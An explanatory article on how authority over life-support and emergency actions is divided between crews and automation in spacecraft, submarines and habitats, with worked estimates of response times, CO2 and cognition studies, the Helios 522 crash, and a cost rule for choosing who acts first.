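# Allocating control authority between humans and automation in closed habitats

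## Control authority where people cannot leave

A closed habitat is a sealed space whose occupants depend on machines for air, pressure or temperature and cannot quickly leave. Submarines and spacecraft are examples, and a Moon base would be another. Much of the machinery runs automatically because the crew cannot constantly operate it by hand. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which actions the automation may take alone, which belong to people, and whose command prevails when the two conflict. These decisions divide control authority, which is the standing right and the technical power to decide and carry out an action on a system. Engineers and astronauts have argued about this division since human spaceflight began. The debate now includes AI agents, which are language-model systems that choose and carry out actions through tools over many steps.

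### An ammonia alarm

Early on 14 January 2015, a red alarm in Mission Control in Houston indicated that ammonia was leaking into the International Space Station. The station sheds heat by passing it from water loops inside the cabin to ammonia loops outside. The two fluids run close together in heat exchangers, and a breach in an exchanger could push toxic ammonia into the cabin air. *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere*, by Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues, lists toxic release as one of the station's three major emergencies, along with fire and rapid loss of pressure.

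According to NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*, station software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between all modules. The crew went to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, closed the hatch behind them, sampled the air and found no ammonia. Meanwhile, controllers on the ground looked for the other signs a real leak would produce and found none.

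CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) reports that confusing telemetry led to a brief cancellation of the first evacuation. Controllers then saw a slight rise in cabin pressure, which seemed much stronger evidence of a leak, and sent the crew back to shelter. Engineers later suspected that the emergency shutdown of equipment had caused the rise. A passing error in one of the station's more than 40 relay computers probably caused the original alarm, and the computer worked normally after controllers switched it off and on again. Three astronauts, wearing masks as a precaution, returned to the American modules about eleven hours after the alarm (NASA's book gives nine hours). Boucher (2015), in *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015*, lists equipment in four modules that shut down because of the false alarm.

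The software could stop the fans without human approval. The crew followed a memorised procedure to leave, and ground controllers powered down cooling equipment and later cleared the crew to return. This division of authority seems sensible even though the alarm was false, because in a real leak, fans left running while someone checked the data would have spread ammonia through the station. But the pressure rise shows that fast protective action can change the readings people need to work out whether the action was right.

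### Authority, ability, responsibility and current control

Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007), in *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, define control authority as the allocation and transfer of operational decisions and of the power to initiate control actions. They apply it to a network of crews, ground controllers and computers, and argue that each spacecraft function needs a primary holder of authority and at least one back-up, with more than one communications path between them. On this view, an allocation ranks the holders of authority and specifies when authority passes down the ranking. Passing control of a function between a person and a machine during operation is called trading authority.

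The right to make that trade is a separate authority, and whoever is doing the work need not hold it. For example, Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, describe a smoke detection algorithm in the station's American segment that can trigger an automatic shutdown of ventilation across the vehicle. The crew or the ground can revoke the software's authority over the fans by sending a command to disable the algorithm.

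Three other things are easy to confuse with authority. Ability is having the means to do the job, including the skill, the tools and enough time. Responsibility is being answerable for how things turn out. Current control is simply who or what is operating the system at this moment. In ordinary operation all of these tend to travel together, which is why people use the words loosely. Emergencies pull them apart, and the station procedures that Chen and colleagues set out contain a case of each:

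- Authority without ability. During a rapid leak, the crew may reopen a hatch to look for the hole if they have enough time left. A large pressure difference across the hatch can make it very hard to open.
- Ability without authority. Any astronaut could carry an American fire extinguisher into the Russian segment and use it. The procedure reserves American extinguishers for American modules unless the commander authorises otherwise in a near-catastrophic situation.
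- Responsibility without current control. The commander has ultimate responsibility for the safety of crew and station. In the first moments after a smoke alarm, software is operating the ventilation, and the commander may not yet know which module is affected.

A designer can hardly eliminate the gaps between ability, authority and responsibility, but some are worse than others. Giving authority to a person or machine that lacks the ability to use it leaves the function uncovered, even though the paperwork shows it as covered. Holding people responsible for something they had no authority to change is unfair and does nothing for safety, because they could not have acted differently. A reasonable rule is that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability.

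Crew members also need to know whether they or the software are currently in control. If a crew member thinks the software is holding the oxygen level when it is in manual mode and waiting for a command, the level can drift, even though both are able and formally authorized to control it. The opposite mistake, where both try to control the same valve, is also a problem but is usually easier to notice.

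These distinctions also apply to complex machines. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates the same four terms, along with autonomy and accountability, to AI-based systems.

### Supervisory control and its ten levels

Most work in a closed habitat falls between hands-on control and complete automation. The usual arrangement is supervisory control, which *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* (Sim, Cummings and Smith, 2008) describes as a person intermittently giving commands to a computer and receiving feedback from it, while the computer is connected to the process itself. The person's job has five parts, usually in this order: planning a task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring what it does, intervening when the plan is finished or the computer needs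 help, and learning from the result. For example, a supervisor might set a target for cabin carbon dioxide, check the trend twice a day and step in when a filter clogs.

Sim and colleagues reprint a 1963 caricature, from the MIT laboratory that worked on Apollo, about how much the computer should do. One side shows a completely automatic spacecraft, in line with an early engineering idea that left the astronauts little to decide except whether to abort. The other side shows astronauts struggling to keep up after getting everything they asked for.

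Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, divided the range between those extremes into ten levels. The table applies these levels to a hypothetical but ordinary decision. Carbon dioxide is rising in a cabin, and a spare scrubber (a unit that removes the gas from the air) is available.

| Level | The computer's part in starting the spare scrubber |
|---|---|
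| 1 | None. A person reads the gauge, decides and throws the switch. |
| 2 | It lists all the options, such as starting the spare, raising the airflow or moving people to another module. |
| 3 | It narrows the list to a few. |
| 4 | It recommends starting the spare. |
| 5 | It recommends starting the spare and does so if a person approves. |
| 6 | It announces that the spare will start in five minutes unless a person vetoes this. |
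| 7 | It starts the spare and then informs the crew. |
| 8 | It starts the spare and informs the crew only if they ask. |
| 9 | It starts the spare and informs the crew only if its own rules call for a report. |
| 10 | It decides everything about the scrubbers and ignores the crew. |

Two of the steps between levels matter far more than the others. The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the crew don't respond. If everyone is asleep, the spare stays off at level 5 but starts at level 6. The step from level 7 to level 8 removes the automatic report to the crew. Without that report, a spare that makes up for a failing main unit also hides the failure, even when the computer was right to start it. The crew may find out that they have no spare left only when the second unit fails too.

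Level 1 is also rarer than people think. Sim and colleagues point out that when Space Shuttle pilots landed "manually", a flight-control computer filtered their inputs. Many switches in a modern cabin work similarly, in that software determines whether the valve moves when a person presses the switch.

Sheridan and Verplank developed the scale while writing about the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. An operator who chose the wrong level might lose the vehicle but would survive. Perhaps for this reason, the scale covers who decides and who is told, but not how long the person has to decide or what state they will be in when their approval is needed.

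### Four stages instead of one number

A single level of automation poorly describes a task with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a function into four stages: sensing (acquiring information), analysis, decision and action. Each stage can have its own level of automation, meaning the share of the work that the machine does in place of a person.

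A leak on the space station shows why this helps. Chen and colleagues describe sensors that track cabin pressure and raise an alarm, but the crew also carry a manual pressure gauge, so people and automation share the sensing. For analysis, onboard computers calculate how much time remains before pressure falls too low, and the crew train to do the same calculation by hand in case they have no computer display. Decisions are also split. Software automatically closes the valves that lead overboard, stops the fans and halts the supply of fresh gas, while the crew choose which hatches to close as they search for the hole. They close most of the hatches by hand. The label "level 7" therefore fits the valve closures but almost no other part of the response.

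Within a single emergency, automation can also have more authority to stop equipment than to restart it. After a smoke alarm in the American segment, software cuts ventilation and oxygen supply and, if the smoke is in an equipment rack, removes power from that rack. The equipment then stays off until the crew or ground controllers turn it back on.

The best worked example involving a life-support function is a 1997 chamber test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues describe in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*. Four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. Plants in a second chamber turned carbon dioxide into oxygen, and an incinerator burned solid waste, using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. A control system had to move the gases among the two chambers and the incinerator.

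It did so in three tiers. A planner worked out how to share oxygen between the crew and the incinerator and when to schedule the airlock. A sequencer chose the order of the gas transfers and ran recovery procedures when something went wrong. The lowest tier dealt with the hardware. The designers arranged things so that a person could replace the automation at each tier, which let them put one function at quite different levels:

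- Most of the time the system ran itself, around the clock for 73 days. In earlier tests engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation; gas transfer now needed six to eight hours of shift work a week, with six hours for each incineration and three for each harvest.
- An engineer could switch off the automatic transfer of oxygen or of carbon dioxide, rearrange the flow by hand, and then give the function back. While manual control was active, the software did not overwrite the engineer's commands.
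- An engineer could leave the automation running and change a setpoint (the target value that a controller tries to hold) or the threshold for an alarm.
- Where no sensor in the gas line could supply a measurement, the software requested laboratory results from the engineers. Here people did the sensing and the machine did the rest, the reverse of what one usually imagines.

Two features of this design call for caution. Manual commands went through the control software, so they could correct a bad strategy, but it is much less clear that they could help if the software itself failed. Also, test engineers outside the chamber operated the controls, while the four people who depended on its oxygen had round-the-clock support from a control room.

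Alemany and colleagues divide the process further, into seven steps. One important addition is confirmation, in which a second party checks a decision before the command is given. They also estimate which combination of crew, ground and computer decides best, and conclude that this depends heavily on the time available. That is plausible, but they assumed how well people and computers perform relative to each other, so their curves illustrate the idea but cannot settle any particular allocation. The four-stage model describes an allocation well, but researchers still disagree about how far any such scheme can predict the crew's performance. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warn that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

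### Submarines, spacecraft, ventilators and plants

Several fields have experience with dividing authority over dangerous machinery, but they differ in ways that affect how useful that experience is here. The most important difference is whether the person who can override the machine is also the person who suffers if it fails.

| | Spacecraft | Submarine | Intensive-care ventilator | Plant control room |
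|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who depends on the machine | The crew | The crew | The patient | Workers on site and people living nearby, if the process escapes control |
| Who holds the override | The crew and ground controllers | The crew on watch, under the commanding officer | Doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists | Control-room operators |
| Are they the same people? | Partly | Yes | No | Only in part |
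| Is escape possible? | By docked vehicle, if the crew can reach it | By surfacing, or with escape and rescue equipment within depth limits | Not for the patient; staff can come and go | Usually, by leaving the site |
| Fallback | Masks, closed hatches, shelter in another module, then evacuation | Emergency breathing air, stored oxygen and carbon dioxide absorbers, then surfacing to ventilate | Squeezing a bag by hand to push air into the lungs | An automatic shutdown to a safer state |

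(A fallback is the simpler, predefined state that a system enters when its controller fails or someone switches it off. The spacecraft column follows the station procedures in Chen and colleagues.)

Ventilated patients and operators at refineries or power stations are useful comparisons for closed habitats, but for different questions. A ventilator, like a habitat's life support, cannot be made safe by switching it off, because the patient needs the next breath whatever the state of the software. Its settings also need continual adjustment, so it is a good case for studying automation that changes settings within limits chosen by a clinician. It is much less useful for studying operators who are themselves in danger, since the nurse who takes over is breathing normally and can call a colleague for help.

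Industrial plants are a better comparison than ventilators for studying automatic shutdowns (trips), barriers against dangerous commands (lockouts) and the temptation to disable either, because plant operators have long had to manage all three. But in many plants stopping the process is the safe response, and a closed habitat cannot assume this. If there is smoke in the next module, turning off a cabin's ventilation makes the cabin safer only for a while, because the people inside are using up the air. Stopping is not always enough in plants either, since a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after a trip.

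Of the four fields, only submarines and spacecraft are real habitats. They have three features that the other two lack or have only in part.

The operators breathe the air they control, so a fault that makes the air bad can impair the judgement they need to correct it. A plan for the crew to take over if the automation fails works only if they are still fit to do so, and the failure itself may leave them unfit.

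Leaving a closed habitat is slow or impossible, and the need to preserve a way out limits other decisions. Chen and colleagues explain that during a leak on the station, no crew member may have a closed hatch between themselves and their assigned escape vehicle. Closing a hatch to protect the station can therefore cut someone off from their vehicle. An automatic system with authority over hatches or doors would need to know where everybody was.

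Outside help may also come late or not at all. Ground controllers did most of the diagnosis of the ammonia alarm on 14 January 2015. Sim and colleagues report that a Shuttle mission had more than 150 people working directly in Mission Control, and that both the Shuttle and the station relied on its support in real time. Dorais and colleagues give a round-trip time of up to 40 minutes for a radio signal to Mars, so a crew there who asked Houston whether an ammonia alarm was genuine would have to decide what to do before hearing the answer. Engineers on Earth recovered the uncrewed Mars rover Spirit after it stopped communicating for three days soon after its landing in 2004, but a crew could not count on being able to wait that long for help.

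The station's rules already allow for a lost link by giving the commander the decision to evacuate, in consultation with Mission Control "when possible". Routine supervision is harder to transfer to the crew because, unlike a single decision to evacuate, it takes many hours. Dorais and colleagues cite a schedule for a Mars base that gives each crew member one hour a day for all monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair, and they note that dozens of people watched the Shuttle's systems day and night. A small crew may hold every override in the habitat and still have nobody awake at the display when one is needed. The allocation therefore has to specify, for each function, a back-up inside the habitat, human or machine, and the point at which that back-up may act without waiting for a reply.

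## Estimating how long people have to act

To allocate control, the designer first lists every function that has to keep working: carbon dioxide removal, air circulation, cabin pressure, oxygen supply, cooling and power. The designer then estimates two durations for each. Time to harm (called "time to effect" in NASA documents) is the time from a fault to irreversible injury if nobody acts. Response time is the time a person needs to notice the fault, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it, plus the time the remedy takes to work.

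A person can hold the function if the response is comfortably shorter than the time to harm. Otherwise, putting a person in charge gives them authority without the ability to act in time. The comparison should use the slowest plausible response, such as that of someone asleep in another room, and the fastest plausible version of the fault, rather than averages. One function may need several entries because it can fail in fast and slow ways. A 90-cubic-metre habitat with four occupants provides an example.

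### Carbon dioxide builds up over hours

Suppose the scrubbers stop but the fans keep mixing the air. Each person breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, so the four together add 167 grams an hour, or 3.8 moles. At 22°C, the ideal gas law gives the rise in partial pressure, which is the part of the total air pressure due to carbon dioxide:

rise per hour = nRT / V = 3.8 × 8.31 × 295 / 90 ≈ 103 pascals, or about 0.1 kPa

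At that rate, carbon dioxide takes about 16 hours to go from 0.4 to 2 kPa.

The inputs are well supported. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) gives a CO2 output of 1.04 kg per person on a day with exercise and 0.91 kg on a day without, which puts the time available to act between 15 and 17 hours. Older measurements that the National Academies collected, of 469 to 500 litres a day, are equivalent to roughly 0.9 kg.

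The starting point of 0.4 kPa equals 3 mmHg, NASA's limit for the one-hour average in a cabin. The end point of 2 kPa equals 15 mmHg, close to the 14.9 mmHg reached in the Apollo 13 cabin in 1970 before the crew adapted spare filters of the wrong shape with plastic bags, tape and a suit hose. Engineers on the ground had time to work out that repair because the carbon dioxide built up slowly.

A limit of 2 kPa makes sense because a designer wants the repair finished while the crew are still fit to do it. It is strictly too low to mark the time to harm, since it does not injure anyone irreversibly. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide* (2007) puts loss of consciousness within 5 to 10 minutes at about 10 kPa, a level the cabin would take almost four days to reach.

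If the circulation fails while all four people are in one compartment of 18 cubic metres, the same gas goes into a fifth of the volume, and the time falls from 16 hours to about 3.

By NASA's figures, a sleeping person gives off carbon dioxide at about two-thirds of the daily average rate, which stretches the 3 hours to almost 5. If the scrubbers fail at bedtime but the air keeps circulating, the crew wake after eight hours to about 0.9 kPa and have most of the day to fix the problem. If the circulation fails at bedtime, they pass 2 kPa well before morning unless an alarm wakes them. Exercise shortens the time available, because half an hour of hard exercise by one person adds nearly as much carbon dioxide as the whole crew do in an average hour.

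The calculation also assumes perfectly mixed air, which is least true when the fans have stopped. Someone in a still corner may therefore have less than 3 hours. NASA notes that fixed sensors can miss local build-ups, so a sensor elsewhere may show nothing unusual.

### A leak takes minutes

When air escapes through a hole into a vacuum, it reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point and can go no faster there. The outflow is then proportional to the pressure left in the cabin, so the pressure falls exponentially:

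P(t) = P₀ e^(−t/τ), where τ = V / (0.58 c A)

Here V is the cabin's volume, A is the area of the hole and c is the speed of sound in the cabin air, about 344 metres a second. The factor 0.58 allows for the air thinning and cooling as it speeds up. For a volume of 90 cubic metres and a hole of 1 square centimetre, the time constant τ is about 75 minutes. For a hole of 10 square centimetres, it is about 7.5 minutes. A rough-edged hole lets through less air than the ideal hole assumed here, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

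The time constant is the time for pressure to drop to 37% of its starting value, and a crew breathing ordinary air from sea-level pressure would be short of oxygen long before that. The 34.5 kPa minimum for living indefinitely in NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* is a total pressure, and ordinary air at that pressure holds only a third as much oxygen as at sea level. A better threshold is about 60 kPa, the pressure at 14,000 feet, at which an airliner's passenger oxygen masks drop. The cabin reaches it in about 40 minutes with the small hole and 4 minutes with the large one.

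A leak is easy to detect, because even the small hole lowers cabin pressure by the first kilopascal in 45 seconds, which a pressure sensor will register. Finding the hole takes much longer, and closing hatches to search for it changes how long the crew has to act. If the hole is on the crew's side of a closed hatch, in the 18-cubic-metre compartment, all the times fall by a factor of five.

### Faster faults, and a rule for slow operators

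Other fields have faults that leave even less time. A submarine steers up and down with horizontal fins called planes. If they jam and hold the boat 10 degrees nose-down at 20 knots, it descends 100 metres in just under a minute. Reversing the propeller or blowing water out of the ballast tanks takes time to work. A patient who cannot breathe unaided and is disconnected from a ventilator has only the oxygen already in the lungs and blood. An adult at rest uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute, so that supply lasts a few minutes at best.

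Because response times are uncertain, nuclear designers in several countries assume that operators do nothing for the first 10 to 30 minutes after a fault. Automatic protection has to keep the plant safe on its own for that long. Operators are free to act sooner, but the safety case cannot depend on it. The rule is crude, but it stops designers from assuming that operators will diagnose the fault quickly and correctly when alarms are most confusing.

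| Fault | Where the count stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers stop, air still circulating | 2 kPa of carbon dioxide | About 16 hours |
| Circulation fails, four people in 18 cubic metres | 2 kPa of carbon dioxide | About 3 hours |
| Hole of 1 square centimetre | 60 kPa of cabin pressure | About 40 minutes |
| Hole of 10 square centimetres | 60 kPa of cabin pressure | About 4 minutes |
| Ventilator disconnection | The patient's oxygen store runs out | A few minutes at best |
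| Submarine planes jam at 20 knots | 100 metres of depth lost | Just under a minute |

A 30-minute allowance hardly affects the two carbon dioxide cases, but it leaves people 10 minutes to deal with the small hole and means they can't be relied on to deal with the large one.

### Carbon dioxide and the crew's judgement

All these figures assume that the crew stay fit to act. If the fault is in the air they breathe, they may become unable to act before the estimated time runs out.

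According to NASA, the crew of the Soviet capsule Soyuz 23 came down in a freezing lake in 1976 and had to close the ventilation to keep water out. Rescuers found them alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide.

The effects of moderate levels are much less clear, and experiments conflict. In *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012) reported the most worrying result. They added pure carbon dioxide to the air of an office-like chamber without telling participants the level, then gave them the Strategic Management Simulation, a computer test that scores how people handle a developing situation on scales such as initiative, use of information and strategy. At 2,500 parts per million (ppm), which many crowded rooms reach, scores on some scales fell to a small fraction of their baseline. At sea-level pressure, 2,500 ppm is about 0.25 kPa, well below NASA's cabin limit.

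Two later studies gave the same test to people more like a habitat crew. They were *Acute Exposure to Low-to-Moderate Carbon Dioxide Levels and Submariner Decision Making* (Rodeheffer, Chabal and colleagues, 2018) and *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition* (Scully, Basner and colleagues, 2019), the second of which Satish co-authored. Keller, Thoolen and colleagues (2026) tested much higher carbon dioxide levels in *Effects of carbon dioxide on physical and cognitive performance*. They simulated an emergency walk back to base in a spacesuit, with a symbol-matching test along the way.

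| Experiment | People | Carbon dioxide | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satish and colleagues | 22 adults, mostly students | 600, 1,000 and 2,500 ppm | 2.5 hours at each level | Worse on six of nine scales at 1,000 ppm and on seven at 2,500; better on one at 2,500 |
| Rodeheffer and colleagues | 36 submariners, 12 at each level | 600, 2,500 and 15,000 ppm | About 2 hours | No significant difference on any of the nine scales |
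| Scully and colleagues | 22 astronaut-like adults | 600, 1,200, 2,500 and 5,000 ppm | About 2.5 hours at each level | Worse on most scales at 1,200 ppm, but mostly at or above baseline at higher levels |
| Keller and colleagues | 15 healthy adults | Seven levels from 0 to 4 kPa (about 39,000 ppm) | 1 hour at each level | Correct answers per minute down 5%; everyone finished the walk |

The choice of test cannot explain the disagreement, since the first three teams used the same one. Scully and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from differences between the participants and from other, unmeasured stresses. Submariners and astronauts are unusually well selected for working under strain, but selection is at best part of the explanation. Pilots are also selected and trained, yet in a simulator study that Safety+Health reported on in 2018, they were 69% more likely to complete manoeuvres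 correctly at 700 ppm than at 2,500 ppm.

The submarine result is also weaker than it looks. With only 12 men at each level, Rodeheffer and colleagues could not exclude an effect that accounts for as much as 18% of the variation in scores. They would probably have detected a decline as large as the one in the 2012 experiment, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Scully and colleagues' results are odd for a different reason, because if carbon dioxide itself impaired judgement at 1,200 ppm, it should also do so at 5,000 ppm.

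Exposure over days or weeks would be more relevant to a habitat, but the evidence on it is old. Rodeheffer and colleagues describe a 1953 US Navy trial in which 23 men spent 42 days on a submarine at 1.5% carbon dioxide, with no loss of problem-solving, coordination or alertness. In 1945, psychologists aboard another submarine thought attention and connected thinking suffered during 68 hours submerged. Carbon dioxide reached 3%, but oxygen was also low, and the observers knew what the crew were breathing.

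NASA's brief acknowledges the conflict but concludes that the CO2 levels now usual in spacecraft and submarines do not reduce their crews' performance. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, since Scully and colleagues themselves call for studies of longer exposures. NASA's 3 mmHg limit does not depend on it, though, because NASA set the limit to keep headaches rare.

For the worked example, the two most useful results are the 1953 trial, at 1.5 kPa for weeks, and Keller and colleagues' experiment, at up to 4 kPa for an hour. Keller and colleagues decided beforehand that a 10% drop in test performance would matter in practice, and they found a drop half that size. They call the threshold arbitrary, and a symbol-matching test is weak evidence of how well someone could diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Still, a crew at 2 kPa could very probably change a filter by following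 a procedure. It would be unwise to count on them for original thinking, particularly after many hours.

The crew cannot be relied on to notice the gas. The submariners at 15,000 ppm rated their air as neutral, much as the other groups did. *Carbon dioxide tolerability and toxicity in rat and man* describes a trial that ended early because the first two men to breathe 12% had side effects. The crew's deadline for carbon dioxide is therefore probably somewhere above 4 kPa, which would come later than the 2 kPa at which the designer wants the repair done.

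### Helios Airways flight 522

Low oxygen can leave people unable to act long before the machine they are controlling is in danger. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigators (AAIASB), reconstructs one such case almost minute by minute.

On the night before the accident, the cabin crew of a Boeing 737 bound for Larnaca in Cyprus heard bangs from a rear service door and saw its seal freezing. After landing, a ground engineer pressurised the cabin to check for leaks, found none and released the aircraft. The cabin pressurisation switch was still set to manual when the next crew took over, probably because of this test. In manual, pilots have to adjust the valves that let air out of the cabin themselves. According to the Aviation Safety Network, these valves were about one-third open, so the cabin could not pressurise after take-off.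 The pilots missed the setting during the preflight procedure and again during the checklists before engine start and after take-off.

The flight left Larnaca for Prague via Athens on 14 August 2005, at 06:07 Universal Time. At 06:12:38, as it climbed through 12,040 feet, a horn warned of low cabin pressure. The same horn sounds on the ground when the aircraft is not correctly set for take-off. Lacagnina (2007) recounts that the captain radioed the company a minute and a half after the horn started and reported the take-off warning, along with a problem with equipment cooling. At about that time, the oxygen masks dropped in the passenger cabin.

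The engineer who had tested the cabin spoke to the captain by radio. He later told police that the captain's description made no sense to him, and that he asked the captain to confirm the pressurisation panel was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were. The captain's last transmission ended at 06:20:21, with the aircraft at 28,900 feet.

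The autopilot levelled the aircraft off at 34,000 feet, followed the programmed route over Athens airport and entered a holding pattern, while controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. At 08:32, the pilot of a Greek F-16 reported that the captain's seat was empty, that someone was slumped over the controls in the other seat and that passengers in masks were sitting motionless. At about 08:49, he saw a person without a mask enter the cockpit and sit in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel within about a minute. The cockpit recorder picked up a distress call at 08:54. The right engine stopped at about 7,000 feet, and the aircraft hit a hillside at 09:03, killing all 121 people on board.

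The pilots were out of contact within eight minutes of the horn, although the fuel lasted more than two and a half hours. An estimate based only on the aircraft would have greatly overstated how long they had to turn a switch. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* explains that, according to the flight data, those on board lost consciousness gradually as the cabin's pressure fell almost in step with the pressure outside. The outside pressure halved in those eight minutes. A hole of about 7 square centimetres would lower the pressure in the 90-cubic-metre habitat at a similar rate.

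The pilots spent almost all of their time on diagnosis. Putting on a mask or turning the selector takes seconds, but they were working on the wrong problem. The ambiguous horn helped to mislead them, and lack of oxygen may have kept them from correcting the mistake, though nobody can now tell how much each contributed. The lesson for a habitat crew is to secure their own breathing at the first sign of a pressure fault, before diagnosing it. The investigators also blamed the airline's safety culture, weak oversight by the regulator and the manufacturer's ineffective response to earlier pressurisation incidents on the same type of aircraft.

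### How NASA uses time to effect

NASA applies the comparison between fault and response when it approves designs. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the rules for spacecraft and habitats beyond low Earth orbit. Its basic requirement is that no single failure may lead to catastrophe. Fire extinguishers, breathing masks and other emergency equipment do not count towards meeting it, because they may not be enough once the emergency has begun.

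Time to effect matters when a designer wants to rely on something other than a working back-up, and the rules are most explicit about this for software. Several computers running identical software can all fail together if they meet the same unexpected condition, so extra copies don't protect against such a failure. NASA prefers a different kind of redundancy, such as a separate system with different software that can control the hazard completely. A programme may instead plan to recover or repair the software, but only if it can do so before the catastrophe. Restarting the flight computers, for example, may take too long in some phases of a mission. Bayt calls the phases in which no response would be quick enough "blackout zones". For these phases, the programme can ask NASA to accept the risk, but it must explain how it has made such a failure unlikely.

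Anyone who asks to exempt hardware from the single-failure requirement must also consider how long the hazard takes to have its effect. If there is too little time to detect the hazard and react, the design must be more robust. The crew must be able to finish any repair before the hazard takes effect, "with margin", and the case for relying on a repair must cover spare parts, tools, procedures and training. Alarms must reach the crew wherever they are, soon enough for them to respond to the fault.

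In the example habitat, the crew has 16 hours to respond to a scrubber failure, so relying on them to repair it is reasonable if the spare is on board and somebody knows how to fit it. A crew repair is reasonable for a circulation failure at night only if an alarm wakes people. The crew could not count on finding and patching a 10-square-centimetre hole in 4 minutes. NASA exempts the pressure shell's walls from the single-failure rule if they meet approved standards and strength margins, so it does not require a second shell as a backup. Designers therefore still have to decide whether a person or the machine should act first in the minutes after a puncture.

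The rules also depend on distance from Earth. Functions that keep the crew alive have to work without any contact with the ground. Bayt allows a possible exception for hazards that develop slowly while a return vehicle is present, since the crew could leave. That works only if the journey to safety is shorter than the time to effect. A lunar crew with 16 hours of tolerable air could not rely on a return to Earth that takes days, unless the vehicle had good air for the trip.

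The rules leave much of the detail to each programme, including how much margin is enough. That choice depends on realistic response times. A team that timed rested astronauts in a simulator, breathing good air and expecting a fault, would underestimate how long a crew needs to respond to faults that spoil the air.

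## Deciding whether a person or the machine acts first

A habitat needs an automatic defence against a hole that the crew has only four minutes to find, but it hardly needs a machine to change a scrubber when the crew has 16 hours to do so. Many faults fall between these extremes. The crew would probably respond in time, but not certainly, and the automatic action does some damage if the alarm is false. The designer then has to weigh the risk of responding late to a real emergency against the risk of responding needlessly to a false alarm.

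### Lists of what people and machines do better

The traditional approach gives each function to whichever is better at it, the person or the machine. The best-known list for this purpose comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints it. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. Fitts was considering the machines of the 1950s, and computers have since overtaken people in several of the abilities listed as human strengths.

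An up-to-date list would have the same problem. Sealing off a leaking module requires speed, where the machine is better, and judgement about whether the leak is real and who is inside, where a person may be better. The list gives no way to weigh speed against judgement. Critics whom Inagaki cites say it is too general and has no numbers. Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers behind the ten levels of automation, pointed out that using the list properly requires data about the particular situation, and that such data mostly don't exist. He recommended keeping the facts about what people and machines each do well but no longer comparing the two, because they complement each other.

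An operator who outperforms the software on average may still do worse at the moment of a fault, for example at the end of a long shift. Inagaki concludes that designers have to decide who does what and when.

Alemany and colleagues include time in their analysis of a lunar outpost. They expect computers to do better at routine functions such as navigation, and people assisted by computers to do better when something unusual happens and the crew needs, for example, a new plan for getting home. In their model, the performance of every combination stays below 100%, however long it has to decide. That seems right, so the designer is always choosing between two imperfect decision-makers.

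### The expected-cost rule

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a way to choose between a person and automation by comparing the average loss from relying on each. The comparison depends on how often each misses a real failure, how often each responds to a false one, how much is gained or lost by right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure was to begin with.

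A simple version of their method starts when an alarm sounds. It needs six quantities:

- q is the chance that the emergency is real.
- L is the loss if nobody stops a real emergency.
- F is the loss from acting needlessly.
- h is the chance that a person acts correctly and in time in a real emergency.
- m is the chance that the machine fails to act correctly in a real emergency.
- f is the chance that a person acts on a false alarm.

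Suppose the machine acts on every alarm. If the emergency is real, it fails with probability m and the loss is L. If the alarm is false, it always acts and the loss is F. A person fails in a real emergency with probability 1 − h, but acts on only a fraction f of false alarms. The average costs per alarm are therefore:

machine acts first: qmL + (1 − q)F

person decides: q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fF

The machine should act first when its cost is lower. Collecting the terms in L on one side and those in F on the other gives the rule:

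qL(1 − h − m) > (1 − q)F(1 − f)

The left side is what the machine saves by stopping real emergencies that a person would have missed or reached too late. The right side is what it wastes by acting on false alarms that a person would have recognised.

Suppose q = 0.3, L = 1,000, h = 0.6, m = 0.01 and f = 0.1, with losses in arbitrary units. Sealing off a module needlessly may interrupt work or separate people for a while, but the loss is small, so let F be 50. The left side is 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.39 = 117 and the right side is 0.7 × 50 × 0.9 = 31.5, so the machine should seal the module.

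Suppose instead that the action is to flood an occupied compartment with gas that puts out fires but can suffocate people. Such a release killed people aboard the Russian submarine Nerpa in 2008, so let F be 500. The left side is still 117, but the right side rises to 315, and a person should decide. The result changes only because a needless release does more harm; the detector, the crew and the machine are the same in both cases.

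The gas example overstates the case for letting the machine act first. The rule assumes that a correct response to a real emergency does no harm, which is nearly true of closing a hatch. But gas harms the people in the compartment whether or not there is a fire. If the harm is the same in both cases, stopping a real fire saves only 1,000 − 500, and the left side drops to 58.5.

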